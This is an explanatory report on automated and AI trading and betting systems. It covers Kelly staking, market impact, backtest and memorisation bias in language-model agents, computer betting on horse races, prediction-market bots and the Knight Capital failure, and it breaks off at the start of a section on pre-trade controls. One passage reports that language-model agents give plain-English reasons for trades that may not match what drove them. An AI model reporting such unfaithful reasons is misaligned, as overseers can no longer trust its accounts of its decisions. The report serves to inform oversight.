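# AI Systems That Trade and Bet for Profit: How They Scale, Who Oversees Them and Who Bears the Losses

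## How a machine makes money in a market, and what limits its growth

An automated trading or betting system is software that decides what to buy, sell or bet on and places the orders itself, to make money for its owner. Statistical betting systems of this kind date from the 1980s. Software now handles most of the trading on large stock exchanges. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) quotes older estimates that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of the trading volume in American shares, though many of those programs only split up and route orders that people have decided on. The newest kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to gather information and place orders by itself. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that thousands of these agents already trade with their users' money, and in 2026 the American broker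 Robinhood made them available to its ordinary customers.

An AI trading or betting system that finds a real mistake in prices can grow much faster than a person with the same insight. A supervisor may be unable to follow its strategy, and when the strategy fails, lenders, other traders or customers can lose money as well as the owners. A few ideas from gambling and finance help explain how likely these outcomes are.

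### Bets, trades and borrowed money

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a certain team wins and nothing if it loses. Buying it can be called a bet or a trade, and either way the buyer stakes money at a price that may be wrong. If the team has a 55% chance of winning, the contract is worth 55 cents, and the buyer gains 5 cents on average for every 50 staked. A share differs mainly in having many possible outcomes and no fixed end date. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) treats the investor's problem as a more complex version of the gambler's, which is to find bets with a positive expected gain and then decide how much to put on each.

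The *edge* is the expected profit per unit staked, given the true probabilities and the price on offer. Here it is 10%, or 5 cents on a 50-cent stake. Nobody observes the true probability, so a system can only estimate its edge. Its *bankroll* is the capital it has available to stake, say $1,000.

Some systems make money without predicting who will win. A *market maker* continuously offers both to buy and to sell, perhaps buying the contract at 49 cents and selling it at 51, and earns the 2-cent difference. It risks losing money to better-informed customers. If someone who knows the contract is worth 55 cents buys it at 51, the market maker loses 4 cents.

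Traders can also borrow to take larger positions. *Leverage* is the size of a position divided by the owner's own capital behind it, so a $10,000 position with $1,000 of capital has a leverage of 10. A 3% fall in the price costs the owner 30% of that capital, and a 10% fall costs all of it. At or shortly before that point, the broker or exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called *liquidation*. The owner takes the loss even if the price recovers an hour later. If the price jumps past the level at which the position would be closed, the loss can exceed the capital. Thorp points out that a person who buys on credit can lose much more than the amount bet, unlike a gambler with a paper ticket.

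### How much to stake

A bettor with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet gets the highest average return by staking the whole bankroll every time, but will almost certainly go broke. The chance of surviving ten bets is about 1 in 400. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) found the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run when the gambler's tips arrive over an unreliable wire. Gamblers and investors now call this rule the *Kelly criterion*.

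Suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll on every even-money bet. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is the chance of winning, the average growth per bet (in logarithms, because the gains multiply) is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

and this is largest when f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.55 the stake is 10% of the bankroll. Growth is then about 0.5% a bet, and the bankroll doubles in about 138 bets.

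Now suppose the system estimates its chance of winning each bet at 0.55, but the true chance is 0.52. It has a real edge of 4%, and every bet has a positive expected profit, yet its bankroll shrinks. In the table, the bankroll starts at $1,000 and wins are assumed to arrive in exactly their expected proportion.

| Stake | True chance of winning | Growth per bet | Bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
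| 10% | 0.55 | +0.50% | $1,650 |
| 10% | 0.52 | −0.10% | $904 |
| 5% | 0.55 | +0.38% | $1,455 |
| 5% | 0.52 | +0.08% | $1,078 |

Staking too much can shrink a bankroll even when the odds are favorable, because a win and a loss do not cancel. At a 10% stake, the pair multiplies the bankroll by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a loss of 1%. With 55 wins in 100 bets, the ten surplus wins more than make up for this, but with 52 wins, the four surplus ones do not. For small edges, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates growth as 2f(p − 0.5) − f²/2, where f is the fraction of the bankroll staked and p is the chance of winning. The gain rises in proportion to the stake and the drag rises with its square, so growth falls to zero at roughly twice the Kelly stake and is negative beyond it. In Thorp's example, with a 53% chance of winning, the best stake is 6%,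 and anyone who keeps staking more than about 12% eventually goes broke.

Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, therefore call the rule dangerous for people whose estimates are wrong. The usual remedy is to stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends. Half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the full stake's growth when the estimate is right, and in the table it still makes money when the estimate is wrong.

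### Why software grows quickly, and what stops it

Kelly says his theory applies only if the bettor can reinvest profits and vary the size of the bets. Software can do both easily and quickly. On paper, 2,000 bets with a 55% chance of winning and a 10% stake turn $1,000 into about $22 million. A person who places two bets a day would need almost three years to make that many, while a program that places 100 a day would need 20 days. A second copy of the program costs little more than the computer it runs on, whereas a second skilled trader takes years to train. One program can also watch thousands of markets at once, so it can find far more mispriced bets.

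Nobody turns $1,000 into $22 million this way, because the last bets would each need someone to take the other side of more than $2 million at the old price. On a betting exchange, there may be $5,000 on offer at 50 cents. The next seller wants 52 cents and the one after that wants 55, and by then the edge is gone. Kelly described the same effect at the racetrack, where all the stakes go into one pool and extra money on an underpriced horse lowers its odds until they are fair. He thought this probably happens in stock speculation too.

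It does, and the size of the effect is known quite precisely. *Market impact* is the movement of a price against a trader caused by the trader's own orders. It follows a square-root law:

impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. For liquid stocks, the exponent was one half within statistical error, and c averaged 0.84. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same exponent for Apple shares in 2024 and 2025, though the margin of error is wide because the test covered only one stock.

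Suppose a stock trades $100 million a day with a daily volatility of 2%, and a program correctly judges that the price is 0.5% too low. An order for 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.17%, which leaves a gain of 0.33% on $1 million. Assuming for simplicity that the full price impact applies to every share in the order, profit peaks at about $6,600 on an order of about $3.9 million and falls to zero at $8.9 million. Even a program with a billion dollars could not earn more from the same forecast. Investors call the amount of money at which a strategy's profit peaks its capacity. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) explains that impact limits capacity because it makes each extra dollar traded more expensive than the last, whereas costs that grow only in proportion to the order leave capacity unlimited.

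Fees reduce every edge and wipe out small ones. A 2-cent fee on the 50-cent contract cuts the expected profit from 5 cents to 3. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of one language-model system whose Sharpe ratio, the return above that of cash divided by its volatility, fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. Only 47 of the 80 systems at the core of the survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reported explicit trading costs, so it is often unclear whether published results would hold up after fees.

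Rivals also reduce a strategy's profit. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Portfolios built on these signals earned 26% less outside the period of the original study, which gives an upper limit for how much of the original result was a statistical accident. After publication they earned 58% less. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between the two figures to investors who had read the papers. Copies of a program make the problem worse even when no outsider has learned its strategy, because each copy's trades move the price against the others. According to *Radical Complexity* (2021), this shared cost can reduce a crowded strategy's profit to zero or below even while its signal remains sound.

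Whether AI makes edges wear out faster is much less certain. Meng and Chen put the half-life of a trading signal at 18 months today, against five to seven years before AI, but the figure comes from a calibrated simulation rather than measurement. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) looked for crowding directly and found that strategies launched alongside many competitors did no worse than their peers. An edge can also disappear for other reasons. Short-term trend-following, which buys what has recently risen, stopped being profitable after 2008. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) concludes that capacity does not explain this, since returns stay flat even when trading costs are excluded.

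### What a person can know about the system

The simplest systems follow written rules. For comparison, Wang ran textbook strategies, including one that buys and sells when moving averages of the price cross. A person can read such a rule, predict what it will do tomorrow, and check afterwards whether an order followed from it.

A learned model has no such text. A statistical model adjusts its internal numbers until they fit past data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A small model with five inputs is still fairly readable, but one with millions of internal numbers is not, even though its owner can print them all. The owner can only test such a model from outside, by changing an input and seeing how the order changes. This works reasonably well as long as the model stays fixed, because the same inputs then normally produce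 the same order.

Language-model agents can explain each trade in plain English, but the explanation may be false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on financial classification tasks in which the inputs that models described as important did not match those that drove their answers. It concludes that a stated reason is a claim to test. If reinforcement learning has also shaped the model's reasoning text, that text is not a record of how the model reached its decision.

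Ren and colleagues argue that existing oversight assumes that a system's logic is written down, that its state is the firm's own book of positions, and that an approved version does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions. They carry information in memory from one session to the next, and an error in it can affect later orders. A vendor can update an agent's model after a firm has approved the agent. *Replayable Financial Agents*, one of the studies in the review, found that frontier models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time, so an inspector who reruns a disputed trade may get a different one. The order records still show what the agent bought, but without a written rule they aren't enough to work out why.

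### Alpha, beta and backtests

If the reasons are unreliable, an owner can look at a system's profits instead, but it is hard to separate skill from market movements and luck. *Beta* is return earned by moving with the market, and *alpha* is return beyond that. Traders also use beta to mean how strongly a system's returns follow the market. A program that keeps half its money in a broad share fund and half in cash has a beta of about 0.5, so when the market rises 12% it earns about 6% without any skill. If it earned 8%, the extra 2 points would be alpha. In a bad year, low beta can look like skill. In 2022 a fund that tracks the American market lost 18.6%, and all six language models in Wang's tests lost less on average, because they had less than half of their money in shares. Across 91 runs in three different markets, none of Wang's agents earned an alpha too large for chance to explain.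 One year of trading is too short to settle much, because the typical standard error on a year's alpha was 7.2 percentage points. An agent would have to beat the return from its beta by about 14 points before anyone could rule out luck.

The obvious way to get more data is a *backtest*, a test of the strategy on past data. Backtests make strategies look better than they are, and the longest-known reason is selection, which means trying many strategies and keeping those that pass. If a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

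Look-ahead bias is the use of information that nobody had at the time of the trade. Even a timestamp can introduce it. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after a headline about good earnings and bets against it after a bad one. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when the test used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening. Many of the headlines had come out in the evening, so the first test used closing prices from before the news was published.

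Language models add a form of look-ahead that timestamps cannot fix, because the model was trained on text about the past. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always naming the more common direction, and the correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.69. For dates after the end of its training data, the correlation dropped to 0.25, which chance could explain. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models often reproduce old financial figures almost exactly, even when researchers mask the names or tell the model to respect the historical date.

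Models' memory of their training data seems to inflate reported profits substantially. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of language-model agents fell by 51 to 62% when the agents were tested on a period after their training data ended. Xu and colleagues rightly caution that the later period is also a different market, so the fall alone doesn't prove that memory was the cause, but the recall experiments make it a likely one. Of the 16 studies in their review to which the question applies, 11 reported nothing about what the model might already have known.

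Trading forward in real time removes the problem of inflated backtests, but it takes time. Roughly 1,100 even-money bets are needed to tell a 55% chance of winning from a 52% one with reasonable confidence. If the backtest showed 55% but the true chance was 52%, a system that staked 10% of its current bankroll on each bet would typically have lost two thirds of its money by then.

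## Computer betting on horse races and prediction markets

Testing a system on future events with real money takes years. Bill Benter, an American gambler, bet on Hong Kong horse races for five years before publishing his method in 1994. Groups that bet by computer in much the same way now supply between a fifth and a third of the money bet on American horse racing. The losses they cause other people are easier to measure than those caused by most trading programs, because all the winnings come out of one pool of bets.

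### How a betting pool sets its prices

Most racetracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which everyone who bets on a horse to win pays into a single pool. The track keeps a fixed percentage, the takeout, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. American takeouts range from 6 to 31% depending on the type of bet, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by seven bettors against racetracks and betting companies. Bettors don't know the final odds when they bet. The displayed odds show what a winning bet would pay if betting stopped at that moment, and they change as new money arrives.

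If a pool of $100,000 has a 17% takeout and $20,000 is on the winning horse, that horse's backers share $83,000, or $4.15 for each dollar staked. Because a fifth of the money is on this horse, the public in effect puts its chance of winning at 20%. A bet on it makes money on average only if the true chance is above 24.1% (1 ÷ 4.15), so a bettor has to forecast a good deal better than the crowd just to break even.

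### Benter's two models

Benter built on *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, a 1986 paper in which Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman fitted a multinomial logit model to 200 races. Such a model gives every horse a score, which is a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race. It then turns the scores into chances that add up to 100%:

Vᵢ = b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + …

fᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

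Here Vᵢ is the score of horse i and fᵢ is its estimated chance of winning. Each x is a fact such as the horse's past speed or the jockey's record. Each b is a weight, and the computer picks the weights that would have given the winners of past races the highest chances. A person can see from the weights how each fact affects the estimate. For example, if the weight on the jockey's record is positive, a better record raises the estimate. Anyone with the weights and the race data can also calculate the estimate by hand.

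Bolton and Chapman found that small bets chosen this way, leaving out longshots, might make a profit. Benter's main improvement was to add the public's opinion. A model built on past results misses things that people at the track may know, for instance that a horse is limping. Someone who trusts the model alone will bet mostly on horses that it rates far above the public's estimate, and those are the horses it is most likely to be wrong about. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a reprint of the 1994 report, therefore combines the two estimates in a second logit model:

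cᵢ = fᵢ^α πᵢ^β ÷ Σⱼ fⱼ^α πⱼ^β

The public's estimate πᵢ is the horse's share of the pool, and past races determine the weights α and β. Suppose the first model gives our horse a 35% chance and the public gives it 20%. If both weights are one half and the first model lowers the public's estimates for all the other horses by the same factor, the combined estimate is about 27%. At a payout of $4.15 per dollar bet, this reduces the edge from 45% to 12%.

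The correction matters even more for the size of the bet. Benter staked a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. For a bet on one horse, the full Kelly stake is the edge divided by the profit on a winning dollar. That is 3.8% of the bankroll if the horse has a 27% chance of winning and 14% if it has a 35% chance. A bettor who trusted the first model alone would stake almost four times the correct Kelly amount, which is ruinous in the long run.

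Benter reported significant profits over the five years. Five Hong Kong seasons contain well over a thousand races, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A rival team led by Alan Woods, using software Benter had originally written, also made millions. Benter later said that his own operations had probably made close to a billion dollars, some of which went to partners.

### Why a good bet stops being good

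Assume the 27% is right. The bettor's own money also goes into the pool, and it lowers the payout on the horse.

| Bet | Payout per dollar | Edge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dollars | $4.15 | 12% | Cents |
| $1,000 | $3.99 | 7.8% | $78 |
| $1,500 | $3.92 | 5.8% | $87 |
| $3,000 | $3.72 | 0.4% | $11 |

In the $3,000 row, the bet raises the pool to $103,000, of which the track pays out 83%, or $85,490. There is now $23,000 on the horse, so each dollar bet on it returns $3.72 if it wins. With a 27% chance of winning, the expected return is $1.004 per dollar. Expected profit peaks at a bet of about $1,500 and falls to zero at about $3,100.

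A program that applied the Kelly formula to the displayed odds without accounting for its own effect on them could easily bet past that point. With a bankroll of $100,000, it would stake about $3,800 and lose money on average. If two competing groups with the same model each bet the ideal $1,500 without knowing about the other, they would bet $3,000 in total and share an average profit of $11. Benter, who still bets, has said that he watches the odds change in the last seconds as all the computer players bet at once, and is amazed that he can still win.

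A betting group that wants to grow has to find more pools, and its software can bet at dozens of tracks. The software can also place exotic bets, such as picking the first three horses in order, which have too many combinations for a person to price before the race starts.

### Rebates make losing bets profitable

The racing industry uses the term computer-assisted wagering for bets that software places at high speed. Californian tracks apply the term to anyone who places more than five bets a second. According to the complaint, such bettors accounted for 8% of American betting in 2003 and about 33% in 2023. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* gives a lower share of 20 to 30% for 2025, or $3 billion to $4 billion.

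Very few people place these bets. The complaint describes Elite Turf Club as the dominant platform for computer groups. *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), the club's letter to California's racing regulator, reports that it has between 12 and 20 customers and requires each to bet at least $20 million a year. At $1,500 a bet, that minimum is more than 13,000 bets a year.

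According to the same letter, Santa Anita, a large Californian track, wants computer groups to get back not much more than 90 cents for each dollar they stake, and Elite reported that the groups were within that target. With the 20% takeout in Elite's example, the average bettor gets back 80 cents. The groups therefore do far better than the average bettor but still lose about 10 cents on the dollar.

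Computer betting groups profit because the track or betting platform refunds part of the takeout on every bet. In the complaint's illustration, a set of bets returns 92 cents on the dollar, so an ordinary customer would lose 8%, while a group with a 13% rebate would gain 5%. Actual rebates are mostly confidential, but Past the Wire's *The Great Contraction*, a critical commentary, says they are often 10 to 15% or more. If this is right, a typical group gains at least as much from the rebate as from its forecasting, and an ordinary customer using the same software would lose money.

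Rebates also raise the limit on growth. In the example above, a 10% rebate raises the most profitable bet from $1,500 to $3,000 and the expected profit from $87 to $311. The extra money lowers the payout for everyone else who backed the horse from $3.92 to $3.72 per dollar bet.

Elite itself calculated the cost to ordinary bettors. In a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout, computer groups stake $20,000 and get back $18,000, which is $2,000 more than the average return on that stake. The $2,000 comes from the other bettors, who stake $80,000 and get back $62,000 instead of $64,000. Their effective takeout is therefore 22.5%, and someone who bets $100 a week loses about $130 a year more than at 20%. If the groups supplied a third of the pool and had the same rate of return, the effective takeout for everyone else would be 25%.

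An older study suggests that Elite's assumptions are realistic. The Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, the industry's investigative agency, looked at North American betting in March 2016. Equibase's *CRW Players Negatively Impacting Payouts* reports that computer players placed 15.9 to 20.2% of the money and collected 17.9 to 23.1% of the winnings. At a 20% takeout, they would have got back 90 or 91 cents for each dollar they bet.

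In its defense, Elite argues that winners in a pool always win at the expense of losers, and that if tracks removed its customers, the next-best bettors would take their place. This is partly right, so 2.5 percentage points is the most that ordinary bettors in Elite's example could gain from a ban, and the true gain would probably be smaller. But Elite offers no evidence that the next-best bettors would win as much, and they would probably not get the same rebates.

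The comparison with airline miles is weaker. Elite and AmTote, the company that processes bets for many tracks, make this comparison in a statement that Thoroughbred Daily News' *Stronach-Owned Entities Respond To Class Action CAW Lawsuit* prints in full. They say that rebates are an ordinary reward for high-volume customers and give no advantage in wagering outcomes. Rebates don't help anyone pick winners, but they make it worthwhile to place bets that reduce other people's payouts from the shared pool, whereas one passenger's air miles don't cost other passengers anything.

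Some critics would prefer a lower takeout for everyone and no rebates. Elite said that with a 12% takeout and no rebates, its customers would keep betting, but much less. The arithmetic supports this. Bets that return 90 cents on the dollar at a 20% takeout would return about 99 cents at 12%, which is still a loss without a rebate, so the groups would have to drop their weaker bets.

### Why the odds change at the last second

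Benter's second model needs the public's odds as an input, and those odds are most informative just before the race. Betting late also gives rivals no time to react. Ordinary bettors see a horse's odds collapse, sometimes after the race has started, because the system takes 13 to 17 seconds to collect and display the last bets. Blockport's *NYRA caps computer-assisted wagers to steady Saratoga odds* reports an example from Marshall Gramm, an economist who uses computer methods in his own betting. In a race at Churchill Downs in Kentucky, late computer bets cut the winner's odds from 12-1 to 5-1 in a pool of about $4.5 million. With a 17% takeout, roughly $360,000 bet on that horse would be enough to cause the drop. Someone who bet $10 expecting a profit of $120 would have made $50.

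Elite disputes how much of this is due to its customers. In a sample of win pools at Santa Anita, computer groups placed about 17% of all the money but 43% of what arrived in the last minute. Elite concludes that other bettors must take 57% of the blame, but a group's share of late money does not measure its effect on the odds. Late money bet in the same proportions as the earlier money leaves the odds unchanged. Only money bet in different proportions moves them, and the groups' models are designed to find such bets. Elite is right that late bets can also help ordinary bettors. In several of the sampled races the groups lost every bet, so people who had backed the winner got more than the odds had shown a minute earlier.

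The lawsuit also alleges that the tracks and platforms rig the pools by giving computer groups special access. Elite denies this. According to its letter, its customers get the same data as everyone else, cannot bet after the pool closes and may never cancel a bet. Their bets do arrive faster, since AmTote can process up to 2,000 a second from one customer. Lawyers for the tracks argue that odds in a pari-mutuel pool have to move with every bet (Past the Wire, *The Right Grievance, the Wrong Lawsuit*). In September 2026, the tracks asked the court to dismiss the case (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools"*). Elite itself calculated the higher effective takeout, so it is real even if the bettors lose in court.

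### What happened when New York set limits

Racetracks have good reasons to tolerate the groups. When Elite's customers returned to Sam Houston, a Texas track, its average handle (the total amount bet) rose from $122,490 to $212,807, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* (2025). In California, about 4% of what the groups bet goes into prize money. Track operators also own the platforms. The racing arm of the Stronach Group, which owns Santa Anita, and the New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the main New York tracks, own Elite. Churchill Downs owns a competitor, Velocity. The companies best placed to restrain the computer groups therefore earn money from them as both track operators and platform owners.

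Thoroughbred Daily News estimates that American betting on horse races would fall from $11.8 billion to about $8 billion without computer betting groups. The estimate assumes that no ordinary bettors would come back if the groups left. The Illinois Racing Board notes that some traditional bettors say they have cut back or stopped because of the groups, though it also mentions competition from sports betting.

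In 2021 NYRA barred computer groups from the win pool during the last two minutes before a race. In February 2026 it extended the ban to its other pools for the last minute before a race, as *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) had announced. It also reserves a few exotic bets for ordinary customers. The ban applies to anyone who places more than six bets a second, so NYRA can enforce it by counting bets and checking the clock, without understanding anyone's model.

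Late swings in the odds fell by more than half after the change. Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that NYRA's index of price volatility in its exacta pools, where bettors name the first two horses in order, dropped from 5.95 in January to 2.59. The size and immediacy of the drop are strong evidence that the groups had caused most of the swings. Two of about 20 groups left. Most of the others moved their bets to just before the cutoff, and quite a few continue betting after it at six bets a second.

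The financial results are harder to interpret. Betting by computer groups fell 48.4% between February and May, while other betting fell 2.6%, slightly less than the national market did, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, admitted the loss of revenue and called it an investment in the customer. Total betting at the summer meeting at Saratoga, New York's most popular, then rose 3.5% to a record $905.4 million, even though computer betting was down by about 29%, according to Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026). Halfway through the meeting, computer groups had bet $27.9 million less than the year before and ordinary customers $26.1 million more.

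Past the Wire reasonably objects that a group that slows down to six bets a second may count as an ordinary customer in NYRA's statistics, and that NYRA has not explained how it classifies such bets. Good weather and larger fields of horses also increase betting. The limits clearly made prices steadier, but it isn't yet known whether they brought ordinary bettors back. Still, the record total is hard to reconcile with the warning that betting would collapse without the groups' late money.

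### Bots on prediction markets

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A buyer's price is fixed at purchase, so the late bets that annoy people at the racetrack don't hurt anyone who has already bought. Fast traders have a different advantage because they can reach a good price before anyone else.

The simplest way for a bot to use its speed is arbitrage, which means buying a combination of contracts for less than it is certain to pay out. If "yes" costs 46 cents and "no" costs 51 cents, the pair costs 97 cents and always pays $1. Other opportunities arise when one event depends on another. For example, a team must win its semifinal to win the final. If "wins the semifinal" costs 40 cents and "does not win the final" costs 55 cents, a bot can buy both for 95 cents. It gets $2 if the team wins the semifinal and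 loses the final, and $1 otherwise.

These trades don't require the trader to predict the event, but they require speed and capital. The first trader takes the contracts on offer at those prices, and there may only be a few hundred. The money is tied up until the event is settled, so a gain of 3 cents on 97 is excellent if that takes a week but poor if it takes a year. The bot also has to buy the two contracts separately, and if the price of the second moves before the bot can buy it, the bot is left with an ordinary bet.

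In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket's trading records for combinations of this kind and found that the accounts that bought them made a total profit of about $39.6 million. This is the best available measurement of what such strategies earn, although it includes trades made by hand. The total is small compared with the billions that computer groups stake on horses each year.

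Some traders exploit other people's bots. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own computers and then settles the trade on a blockchain, a public shared ledger, but a trader can sometimes make the settlement fail. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes how people exploit this. In one scheme, a trader ran ten accounts that each offered a fake arbitrage opportunity in a speed-skating market, to lure bots into building up a position. If part of a bot's purchase fails to settle, the bot no longer owns every outcome, and its supposedly riskless trade can lose money.

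In another scheme, a trader bets on five-minute movements in cryptocurrency prices just before the result, lets the trade settle if it is winning and cancels it if it is losing. One account won 286 of the 287 positions it allowed to settle. Because the account was canceling its losing bets, this record is not evidence of forecasting skill.

Market making is the other main business for bots. A market maker loses money when it trades with better-informed customers, so it needs software to withdraw its offers within moments of any news, such as an injury to a star player. Ordinary customers benefit because they can buy or sell at any time without waiting for another person who wants the opposite trade.

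Kalshi advertises that it has no "house" and that its users bet against each other. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) points out that many of those users are professional trading firms, and that Kalshi offers them special benefits in return for making markets. Kalshi's affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading, profits when the customers on the other side of its trades lose. The arrangement resembles the racetracks' ownership of Elite and Velocity, and it has also led to a class action.

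### How much of the gap is due to AI

Most ordinary accounts lose money. Kalshi told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one in a recent month, so about 74% lost money. The newspaper's own study of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts found that fewer than 2,000 made 67% of the profits. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* reports both figures but wrongly describes the second as a share of the money wagered. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* says that more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the November 2026 American midterms lost money, and that the top 1% took 91% of the profits, or roughly $23 million.

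These numbers are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. If everyone bought contracts at a fair price of 10 cents, 90% of buyers would lose. Profits also go mostly to the accounts that bet the most, so a few large accounts would take a big share even if every trade were a coin toss. To show that some traders are more skilled, a study would have to check whether the accounts that won in one period also won in the next.

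The Kiplinger column blames AI that can analyze, place and close bets at any hour, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect of that ability. The evidence on particular strategies points mostly to other causes. Simple arbitrage doesn't require intelligence, only noticing that two prices such as 46 and 51 add up to less than 100, so the profit goes to whoever is fastest and has the capital ready. The 99.7% winning record came from a flaw in settlement. Market makers on Kalshi benefit from their technology, but also from terms that ordinary customers don't get.

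Inside information is another possibility, and it is hard to measure. Both exchanges forbid insiders to trade on what they know, but the account of an official who buys a contract the day before an announcement looks much like that of a lucky guesser or a very good AI.

AI has the clearest role when a bot has to read contracts. The link in the semifinal example is easy to see, but an exchange has thousands of contracts in plain English, and the links between them are often less obvious. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for such links in 2025. It sometimes got stuck in reasoning loops and could not process large sets of markets at once. Models have improved greatly since then, so this kind of arbitrage has probably become easier to automate. Nobody has measured how much of the profit on prediction markets comes from it. Polymarket's ledger shows every trade, but not what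 software, if any, was behind it.

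## Knight Capital's 45-minute loss in 2012

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, SMARS. The software passed customers' orders to stock exchanges and made no forecasts of its own. In about 45 minutes, it bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered.

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

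### The eighth server

SMARS split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders. For an order to buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each, keep count of the shares bought, and stop at 1,000.

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted executed shares to an earlier point in the program. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, and the fault did no harm while the function was off.

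In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which would start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new code on servers that had it, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages starting on July 27, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

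The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when SMARS processed some orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees got 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

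### Ten million dollars a minute

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the newly installed code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, so more orders started Power Peg and the problem got worse.

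The faulty function processed only 212 customer orders, which led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. The totals below are from the SEC, and the averages are over 45 minutes.

| | Total | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $10.2 million |

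The trades were in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

Knight's long and short positions nearly cancelled out, so a rise or fall in the whole market can explain little of the loss. A 1% move would have changed the value of the combined position by only about $3.5 million. Most of the loss must have come from the cost of trading, mainly from the effect of Knight's own orders on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight had bought at prices its own orders had pushed up and sold at prices they had pushed down, and then had to reverse those trades.

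The loss per minute is a rough average, because the failed repair sped up the trading and the final loss depended on how Knight got out of its positions. Even so, it shows how little time people had to limit the losses. The SEC does not report when the technicians found the cause, only that orders kept going out while they searched. Fifteen minutes would be quick for tracing a fault to a function unused for nine years, but at the average rate Knight would have lost about $150 million in that time.

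Knight could have stopped the loss by disconnecting its router, SMARS, even without knowing the cause. But SMARS normally carried at least 1% of all trading in American shares, so disconnecting it unnecessarily would have been expensive. Knight had no procedure that told employees when to disconnect a faulty system, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance.

### Checks that could have stopped the orders

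A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Knight had several, but most checked orders before they reached SMARS, so they could not catch errors that SMARS introduced.

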